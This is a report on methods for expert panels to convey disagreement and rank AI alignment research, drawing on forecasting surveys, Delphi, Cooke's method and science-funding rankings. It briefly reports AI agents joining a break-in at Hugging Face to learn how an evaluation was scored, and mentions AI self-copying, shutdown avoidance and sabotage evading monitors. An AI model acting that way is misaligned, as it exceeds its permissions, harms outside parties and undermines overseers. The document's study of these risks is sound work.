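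It is often easier to find out how many people hold a view and who they are. Miller argues that a consensus is more trustworthy when people with different employers, politics and methods share it, because a common interest is then less likely to explain their agreement. The same reasoning applies to dissent. If a private survey of 200 alignment researchers found that 60 of them, spread across universities, companies and nonprofits, doubted a claim, the split would be real. If only three doubted it and all three consulted for the same developer, a report could mention their argument in a sentence without calling the field divided. Oreskes did a similar count of papers on climate change and found that none of the 928 abstracts in her sample rejected the view that humans were causing it. Counting papers can miss people who can't get published or whose employers won't let them publish, so an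 anonymous survey would be better for AI.

A financial interest doesn't make someone wrong. The three consultants might know something the other 197 don't, so a panel should still check their evidence. It should also be as suspicious of warnings as of reassurances, since some safety organisations depend on donors who expect a catastrophe.

How dissenters respond to new evidence can also indicate whether they are sincere. People who manufacture doubt keep asking for more research, however strong the evidence becomes. Before reviewing the evidence, a panel could ask each member to write down what result would change their mind. A dissenter who gets that result and immediately demands another study is probably not arguing in good faith. Members of the majority should answer too, because they may be just as unwilling to change their minds.

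## How can a report show deep disagreement and still be useful?

AI experts disagree too widely about the technology's future for a panel to give funders a single honest forecast. A panel can still report how much its members disagree and what evidence would reduce that disagreement, which may help a funder more than a vague statement they can all sign.

### How far apart are AI experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers whom governments would probably consult. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

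LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey in which 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them at the time. The median estimate was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts, about 70 people, said more than 81 percent, and another quarter said less than 30 percent.

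The experts also disagreed widely about medicine. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in the US in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10 percent.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total spread came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. A minister who consults one careful expert will therefore miss about half of the spread, even after taking that expert's whole range of uncertainty seriously. The professions hardly differed in their views, so a panel with equal numbers of computer scientists and economists could easily leave out one side of an argument. Organisers would do better to survey candidates' views before choosing members.

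Most people's views also change slowly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale with credit cards at level seven and electricity at level eight. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their answer from nine months earlier.

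The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death, within five years, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert's estimate was 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be and still give very different overall estimates, because they expect different systems. A panel should ask separately how fast AI will progress and how dangerous the resulting systems would be.

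Small differences in wording matter too. LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most will. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

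Clearer questions would remove only some of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when powerful AI will arrive and how risky it will be.

### An eight-week attempt to agree

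In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants were all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts.

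The sceptics and the worried participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their forecasts.

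Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. They disagreed much more about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

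The participants then looked for "cruxes", meaning events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. The sceptics cared most about evidence on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI harmfully seeking power, while the worried group cared most about evidence on progress in alignment research.

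The estimates are now more than three years old, and most of the questions resolve in 2030. AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance in 2022, and subject experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. But neither group in the 2023 project treated most advances in AI ability as strong reasons to change its mind about catastrophe.

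The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored. The attack did real harm outside a test, but it didn't show that an AI system could copy itself and resist a determined effort to shut it down. It would therefore not settle the METR crux. The institute doesn't appear to have asked the original 22 participants whether the break-in changed their estimates.

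### Signed dissents

The most direct way to report a disagreement is to let the minority write its own statement. The US National Academies give committee members this right and usually print a dissent as an appendix to the report.

A published dissent can identify a question worth studying, as one did in a 2002 report on fuel-economy standards. Most of the committee estimated that the shift to smaller, lighter vehicles had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, replied that the data could not support such an estimate, partly because nobody had properly separated the effect of a car's weight from that of its size. Ten years later, the US road safety agency published an analysis that tried to separate them. It found that reducing weight caused a statistically clear increase in deaths only among lighter cars.

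In 2011 the economist Anthony Lo Sasso dissented from an Institute of Medicine report on which preventive services insurers should cover for women without charge. He complained that the 16-member committee had worked too fast and without clear criteria, so the members' preferences had shaped the list. The other members rejected this in a printed reply, and the government adopted their recommendations within two weeks. Funders reading a ranking of alignment research would want to know about a similar complaint, even if they followed the majority.

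Signed dissents are rare. A dissenter has to write a separate argument, usually unpaid and near the deadline, and publicly disagree with colleagues who may later review their grant applications. The chair can also often prevent a dissent by softening a sentence. So the absence of a dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Even when there is a dissent, readers can't learn from it about members who had doubts but decided not to sign.

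### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC reports uncertainty with calibrated language, fixed terms that its authors are supposed to use consistently throughout a report. Since 2010, they have first rated the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they choose a term from a second scale, where "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent.

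The IPCC's defined terms are a big improvement on phrases such as "a serious possibility", which let American intelligence analysts sign the same sentence while meaning opposite things. But readers don't interpret the terms as the IPCC defines them. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on sentences from an IPCC report. Their typical figures for "very likely" were well below 90 percent, even when they could look at the IPCC's table of definitions. In 2014 Budescu's team reported the same tendency to read the terms as closer to 50 percent in samples from 24 countries. People's figures were closer to the IPCC's when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words.

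Readers also mistake a likely range for the full range of possibilities. The IPCC's 2013 figure of 82 centimetres for sea-level rise, for example, was the top of a "likely" range under high emissions. By the panel's definition of "likely", the true figure had up to a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range. Several IPCC authors had to write to *Science* that year to explain that the top of a likely range was not an upper limit.

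The larger problem for a divided panel is that its members have to agree on one word. If alignment researchers' estimates of some danger range from 1 to 50 percent, "unlikely, low confidence" would hide that some of them think the danger is about as likely as not. The panel could print the individual estimates, without names, and use the confidence scale only to describe the evidence.

### Anonymous rounds

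The Delphi method collects those estimates without letting a famous member sway the others. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and let the experts revise their answers. The organisers repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation in California. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires and some corrections by the organisers, they ranged from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that the method produces agreement, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were accurate.

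Later researchers tested Delphi on questions with known answers, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is a fairly good record, although many of the participants were students rather than experts. Fred Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that agreement in Delphi groups came mainly from pressure to conform, which anonymity reduces but can't remove when people still see what the majority thinks.

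*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, with 272 participants from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The first round was in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous reasons for them. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants.

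The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. The organisers set a strict test of consensus for these ratings. More than 60 percent of answers had to match the median, and at least 90 percent had to fall within one point of it on a five-point scale. As one might expect, the experts agreed more often on the clearest cases, meeting the test for 81 percent of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

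After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, the disagreement that matters most for safety research. This may be partly because the survey form showed them their earlier answers already filled in, so keeping those answers took no effort. But Saeri and colleagues were right not to force the estimates into a consensus.

On average, the Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, assuming no new safeguards. LEAP's median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. The definitions explain much of the gap. LEAP defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi threshold was 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion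 in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The Delphi figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

A funder can't turn these results directly into a research budget, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work. A risk could top their list even if more research would do little to reduce it.

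### Cooke's method: weighting experts by a test

The methods described so far either give every expert's estimates equal weight or leave readers to decide whom to trust. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. It is a form of expert elicitation, in which organisers collect each expert's estimates separately and then combine them.

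The organisers write at least ten test questions in the experts' field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. A calibration score measures how plausible the expert's record would be if the ranges really did contain the truth that often. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by answering "between 0 and 100 percent". The organisers multiply the two scores to get the weight of the expert's answers on the questions the panel cares about.

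Take two experts and ten test questions. Expert A's 90 percent ranges contain the truth nine times, exactly as they should. Expert B's contain it four times. If B's ranges were honest 90 percent ranges, a record that bad would happen only about once in 7,000 tries. The full method also checks whether the truth falls above or below the middle estimate, but a simpler version that counts only hits and misses uses

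test statistic = 2 × n × [h × ln(h / 0.9) + m × ln(m / 0.1)]

where n is the number of questions, h is the share of hits and m is the share of misses. For A the statistic is 0. For B it is 20 × [0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1)], or about 15. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would give a statistic at least that large, which a standard statistical table (chi-squared with one degree of freedom) puts at 1 for A and about 0.0001 for B. Suppose B's narrower ranges earn twice A's information score.

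| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contain the truth | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.98% | 0.02% |

A and B are then asked what share of a model's sabotage attempts a new monitoring system would catch. A says between 20 and 60 percent, and B says between 85 and 95 percent. B's optimistic estimate would count for half of the combined forecast with equal weights, but for almost nothing under Cooke's method. In practice the organisers usually set a minimum calibration score, which B would not meet, so B's estimate would get no weight at all.

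The scores are harsh when there are few questions. An expert with seven hits out of ten would have a calibration score of about 0.08, less than a tenth of A's. But a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about 7 percent of the time, so ten questions are barely enough to separate overconfidence from bad luck.

Researchers have used the method on volcanoes, disease and ice sheets. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used it to combine the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists. The combined estimate was at least a 5 percent chance that the sea would rise by more than two metres by 2100 under high emissions. The IPCC had left this kind of extreme possibility out of its 2007 range.

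In 2008 Robert Clemen tested whether weighting experts by performance improves forecasts. He used questions that the organisers had not used to set the weights, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test of this kind in 2017 and found that weighting by performance did better in 26 of 33 studies. The record is favourable, but Cooke invented the method and so is not the most neutral judge of it, and none of these studies was about alignment.

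### What could alignment researchers be tested on?

Good test questions for an alignment panel would bear closely on the decision and have answers within months. Organisers could ask several laboratories to hold back results until the experts had answered. They might ask the experts to estimate how many sabotage attempts a monitor caught on a new model, how much an interpretability tool's accuracy fell when researchers moved it to a larger model, or how many of ten published findings another team could reproduce. Staff of a laboratory that supplied results would have to skip the questions based on them.

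The mix of questions would affect who got the most weight. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across the first 38 questions to resolve. But on four of the AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. A test made only of AI questions would have favoured the experts. Similarly, a test full of questions about interpretability results would favour interpretability researchers, so each research agenda should supply an equal share of the questions.

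Critics also object that being right about next year may not make someone right about 2050. The tournament offers some support for this, because the people who forecast the 38 questions most accurately were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. Their accuracy is therefore no reason to side with either camp. But this doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, since nobody knows the long-run answers yet. Many of the 38 questions were also about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of always predicting no change.

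A panel could therefore use Cooke's weights for forecasts about the next year or two, and report longer-term judgements unweighted with their full spread. It should also publish the plain median for comparison. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and calculating it didn't require testing the forecasters.

### Turning a dispute into a study

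Disagreement can also help a funder choose what to study. Each side writes down its current estimate, names an observation that would change it, and says what the new estimate would be after each possible result. If one affordable study could check for that observation, and either result would narrow the gap between the estimates, the study is a good candidate for funding.

A supporter of interpretability might think there is a 60 percent chance that today's tools will detect hidden aims in models built two years from now, while a doubter puts it at 20 percent. They agree on a trial in which one team trains 20 models, some with hidden aims, and another team has to find those models using only interpretability tools. If the second team succeeds, the supporter will move to 80 percent and the doubter to 60. If it fails, they will move to 30 and 10. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from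 40 points to 20.

Each person's figures have to be consistent. The supporter's figures make sense only if they give the team a 60 percent chance of success, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. The doubter must give it a 20 percent chance, because 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20. Anyone whose figures don't add up this way hasn't thought through how the result would affect their view.

METR (2025) tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked for the chance that AI progress would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for two years before 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When participants were asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, narrowing the gap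 from 12 points to 2.5. Success on an existing set of day-long tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected it. A funder who wanted to settle this dispute should therefore pay for month-long tests rather than more short ones.

The same survey found a dispute that no listed observation would settle. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration. These figures are rough because the survey had only 18 participants, but they suggest that the funder should first pay someone to find out why the two groups disagree.

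A report can help by identifying the main source of a disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. More forecasts of arrival dates would do little to settle this disagreement.

Opponents should design the study together and commit to the method before they see any data, so that the losing side can't blame the method afterwards. Psychologists have done this to test whether conservatives or people at the political extremes are slower to change their minds when they see new evidence. Bowes and colleagues (2025) registered their plans in advance and tested three rival hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 people in total. The effects were very small and gave little support to strong claims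 about either group.

A study can't settle some disputes, because the two sides want different things. Saeri and colleagues point out that better data could in principle settle experts' disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but mostly not their disagreements about who should be responsible for it. If members of an alignment panel accept the same forecasts but have different values, the panel can show the funder which research to prioritise under each set of values and let the funder choose. When the dispute is about facts, the panel still has to decide which possible studies are worth their cost, so it needs a way to score them.

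## How can experts rank research instead of listing it?

Panels tend to list research priorities instead of ranking them because a list includes every member's field, and nobody has to tell a colleague that their work should get less money. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Casper and Mindermann, and the geoengineering committee's research agenda are both lists of this kind.

An unranked list leaves the hard choices to officials who know less than the panel. Joel Parriott, a former White House budget official, says in Scientific American's *This Report Could Make or Break the Next 30 Years* that astronomers' rankings helped him make such choices. If a project ranked low, "we knew it didn't have the community's endorsement", and he could turn its supporters away.

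Astronomers, particle physicists and global health researchers have all found ways to rank research.

### Astronomy's decadal surveys

About every ten years, the US National Academies appoint a committee to set priorities for astronomy. NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy use the results to plan their spending. The seventh of these decadal surveys, the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), first came out in 2021.

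Astronomers sent in almost 900 papers that proposed projects or described problems. Specialist panels chose the most important scientific questions and the most promising projects, and a steering committee combined their choices into one programme. The agencies had told the committee roughly how much money to expect. Even in NASA's most optimistic forecast, its astrophysics budget would grow by about 2 percent a year after 2025. The committee expected costs to rise by 2.7 percent a year, so it had to plan for a budget that would buy a little less each year.

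People who want to build a telescope tend to underestimate its cost. The 2001 astronomy survey gave top priority to what became the James Webb Space Telescope, which was estimated to cost about $1 billion but ended up costing about $10 billion. The 2010 survey was the first in space science to commission independent cost estimates for all major projects, according to the National Academies' *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016). *51 U.S.C. Chapter 203* (2010) calls for such estimates "whenever possible".

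For the latest survey, the Aerospace Corporation, a contractor, compared large projects with similar past ones. It then estimated a budget and schedule that each project would have a 70 percent chance of meeting. The National Academies explain that the contractor's estimates were typically more cautious than the project teams' own.

The committee set priorities within categories, such as large observatories on the ground, rather than ranking everything in one list. In that category it ranked two giant optical telescopes first, at a cost to NSF of $1.7 billion, followed by CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the oldest light in the universe. The committee also backed NASA's plan to close SOFIA, an observatory on a converted airliner, and NASA stopped flying it in 2022.

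Survey committees also write decision rules, which tell agencies what to do if costs rise or money falls short. For example, the latest committee wanted a new radio observatory to pass a review of its design, prototype and costs before construction began. The National Academies describe several such decision points, where an agency can shrink a project or, if money is plentiful, expand it. An alignment panel could likewise state which agenda a funder should cut first. This is much easier to agree on before anyone knows whose grant is at risk.

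### P5 ranks projects within a budget

US particle physicists have a similar body, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5. In 2022 the Department of Energy and NSF asked it for a ten-year plan under two budgets. The smaller would grow by 2 percent a year, and the larger would follow the higher amounts Congress had authorised and then grow by 3 percent a year. P5 assumed 3 percent inflation, so under the smaller budget it had to plan for a shrinking programme.

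Physicists had already drawn up proposals in a long community exercise, and together these would have cost many times the larger budget. P5 judged the medium and large proposals first on scientific merit and then on how ready they were. A separate group of project experts checked the costs, schedules and risks of the large ones.

P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024) gives top priority under either budget to finishing and running existing projects. It then ranks five major new ones:

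1. CMB-S4, which the astronomers had also endorsed;
2. a second phase of DUNE, an experiment that sends a beam of neutrinos through the Earth to distant detectors;
3. a US share in a "Higgs factory", a collider in Europe or Japan for studying the Higgs boson;
4. a more sensitive dark matter detector;
5. IceCube-Gen2, a larger neutrino detector at the South Pole.

P5 also named the projects it had turned down or postponed and gave reasons. A Higgs factory in the United States would have needed a budget several times larger. A proposed telescope for mapping galaxies had good scientific aims, but its design and cost estimate were not mature enough. The country could afford only one of two proposed dark matter detectors. These explanations help the losing teams, because a team with an immature design can improve it, while a team whose project is too expensive needs a different plan.

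The order of some items depended on the budget. The second phase of DUNE included a more powerful beam and a third far detector. P5 would normally have upgraded the beam first, but under the smaller budget it put the detector first. Either would eventually produce the same amount of data from the beam, but the detector could also observe neutrinos from exploding stars and was more likely to attract foreign money. An alignment panel could also have a different first choice at £10 million than at £50 million, so it should rank agendas at more than one level of funding.

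### Did the agencies follow the rankings?

CMB-S4 had very strong support. P5 endorsed it in 2014 and 2023, and the astronomers endorsed it in 2021. In 2024 the team learned that the South Pole site would be unavailable for about a decade and redesigned the project for Chile alone, according to a timeline from the National Academies (2025). In July 2025 the Department of Energy and NSF withdrew their support for the roughly $900 million project, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations*.

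P5's other new projects have not done much better. Rameika (2026) reports in *HEP to DPF*, a presentation on the Department of Energy's particle physics programme, that the department has paused the dark matter project and will not consider starting DUNE's second phase until after 2030. It is still deciding how much it can contribute to a Higgs factory, and it has no part in IceCube-Gen2. Both of P5's budget scenarios assumed growth, but the programme's budget fell by 2 percent from 2025 to 2026, and the White House asked for a further 9 percent cut in 2027. P5 would have been more useful if it had also planned for a falling budget.

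The agencies did follow some of the advice. The department fully agreed with P5 that it should finish existing projects first. It is also helping fund smaller telescope projects that can do some of CMB-S4's science. Congress has told NSF to take both of the astronomers' giant telescopes to the final design phase, according to the National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026). SpaceNews reported that a 2020 review of an earlier survey on solar and space physics found that agencies had generally carried out the survey's advice well, despite receiving less money than expected. Rankings seem to influence how agencies divide the money they have, but a high rank can't protect a project when the total budget falls.

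Critics worry that these rankings favour incumbents, and P5's experience partly supports them. According to Rameika's presentation, existing projects will take all the money available for the next five years, leaving none for new ones. Large projects can also crowd out smaller ones. Thomas (2016), in *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*, describes how astronomy's increasingly expensive top priorities produced breakthroughs but put pressure on medium-sized projects.

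Physicists have good reason to protect existing projects, since a half-built detector is useless, but alignment researchers usually have less reason to. If a funder stops an interpretability programme halfway, the papers and tools it has already produced are still useful.

### Scoring each option separately

Astronomers and particle physicists rank projects mainly by discussion, so a famous member or an early speaker can sway the rest. In global health, the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method reduces this risk by having each expert score the options alone. Fifteen experts developed it over 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007, with World Bank funding, according to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*.

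The organisers first define the health problem, the people affected, the period in which they want results, and whether the funder prefers safe or risky research. Experts then propose research questions. The organisers merge these into one list and choose criteria for judging them, such as whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, and whether it would reach poor people. Each expert scores each question on each criterion, answering yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leaving a blank if they don't know enough.

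The organisers average the answers for each criterion, ignoring blanks, and combine the averages:

priority score = (w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + … + wₖ × Sₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where S is the average score on a criterion, w is the weight of that criterion and k is the number of criteria. *Ideometrics* explains that organisers can also drop any option that scores too low on an essential criterion. They can estimate the uncertainty in the final score by recalculating it many times with random samples of the experts' answers.

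The weight given to each criterion can change the ranking. Suppose experts score agenda X at 0.9 for answerability and 0.4 for its likely effect on safety, and agenda Y at 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, X ranks higher, with an average of 0.65 to Y's 0.60. If effect counts double, Y ranks higher, with 0.63 to X's 0.57.

People other than the experts can choose the weights. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* describes a project in which clinicians and researchers will score the options while local stakeholders weight the criteria. This division is sensible because researchers know more than the public about whether a study would work, but have no special authority to decide how much fairness should count against speed. For alignment, a government could ask a citizens' panel how much weight to give to preventing a remote catastrophe, then apply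 that weight to the experts' scores.

CHNRI exercises usually report a measure of agreement too. The organisers calculate the share of experts who gave the most common answer on each criterion, then average those shares across all the criteria. If nine out of 12 experts say yes on one criterion and six out of 12 say yes on another, agreement is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2, or about 63 percent.

This measure can miss a serious split. Suppose six of 12 experts are undecided about an option, three say yes and three say no. The average is 0.5 and agreement is 50 percent. If six say yes and six say no, both figures stay the same, although the experts now form two opposing camps.

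Health researchers have published more than 200 CHNRI exercises, which shows that the method is popular but not that funders follow the results. Low participation is also a problem. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, organisers asked 348 experts for ideas and received them from 74. The people who propose questions often score them too, so a popular field can supply both more questions and more scorers who favour them.

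### An attempt to rank AI safety research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried something similar for AI. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Each chose the categories they knew about and rated areas within them.

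The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

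| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
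| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate, a form of scalable oversight | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 60 | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The experts generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The results also suggest that "interpretability" is too broad a category to rank, because checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th while tracing the features and circuits inside a model came 60th.

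The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 3, it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional. They left out 29 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, because too few people had rated them. A funder can't infer from their omission that these areas matter less.

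The experts were also rating fields they had chosen to work in. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Most researchers would say the same of their own work, so this is not as strong a signal for funders as O'Brien and colleagues consider it. The survey was anonymous and did not link ratings to the raters' own specialties, so nobody can measure this bias.

The scoring rule also caps importance at 5, so an area that one expert thinks could prevent human extinction may score the same as an area that another expert thinks would prevent an accident killing 101 people. Researchers who worry most about remote catastrophes would want a scale that distinguishes between the two.

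### Two agendas with the same average

Suppose the ten members of an alignment panel score two agendas from 0 to 10 on how much good a year's funding would do. All ten give agenda A a 6. Five give agenda B a 10, and five give it a 2. Both agendas have a mean and median of 6.

The members all consider agenda A middling and none of them thinks that of B, but a funder who saw only the averages would treat the two as equals. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0 for A and 4 for B. The panel should publish that figure beside the average or, better, publish all ten scores without names, since a standard deviation doesn't show whether the members form two camps or are scattered across the scale.

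The spread matters because it can change what the funder should do. Suppose one of the two camps is right about B, the funder thinks each is equally likely to be right, and a study could show which one is. Without the study, either agenda has an expected value of 6. With it, the funder can choose B if B is worth 10 and A if B is worth 2, for an average of 8. The study is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than a quarter of the budget, because three-quarters of 8 is 6, the value expected without the study.

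Real studies are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the average would fall to 7.2, and the study would be worth at most a sixth of the budget. It would be worth nothing if the two camps agreed on the facts but differed in their values. For agenda A, the members' scores give no reason to run such a study.

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts disagreed more about the importance of building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically than about any other area in the ranking. Twelve experts rated this area, with an average of 3.92 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Fourteen rated the importance of better methods for evaluating AI, with a similar average of 4.14 but a standard deviation of about 0.7.

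Verifiable systems and research on controlling who can access a model both received a promise score of 13.06, but for different reasons. All four people who rated access control thought it important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder might pay for a decisive test of verifiable systems and a much larger programme on access control, but could not have worked that out from the promise scores alone.

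### Why fund the agenda that came third?

A funder with a good ranking still shouldn't give everything to the winner. The first few million pounds usually pay for an agenda's best people and easiest experiments, so each further million achieves less. Suppose a panel ranks AI control first, interpretability second and scalable oversight third, and estimates the benefit of each successive £10 million as follows:

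| Agenda | First £10 million | Second £10 million | Third £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A funder with £30 million would get a benefit of 17 by spending it all on control and 24 by splitting it equally among the three agendas, even though control is the best of the three at every level of funding.

The best use of a grant also depends on what other funders spend. If AI companies already spent £20 million on control and £10 million on interpretability, the next £10 million would bring a benefit of 2 for control, 4 for interpretability and 6 for scalable oversight. Scalable oversight, which came last in the ranking, would then be the best choice because other funders had neglected it. O'Brien and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking what an *additional* $10 million would achieve. But if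 several funders followed the same ranking and each gave $10 million to the top area, most of them would get less benefit than the experts had predicted.

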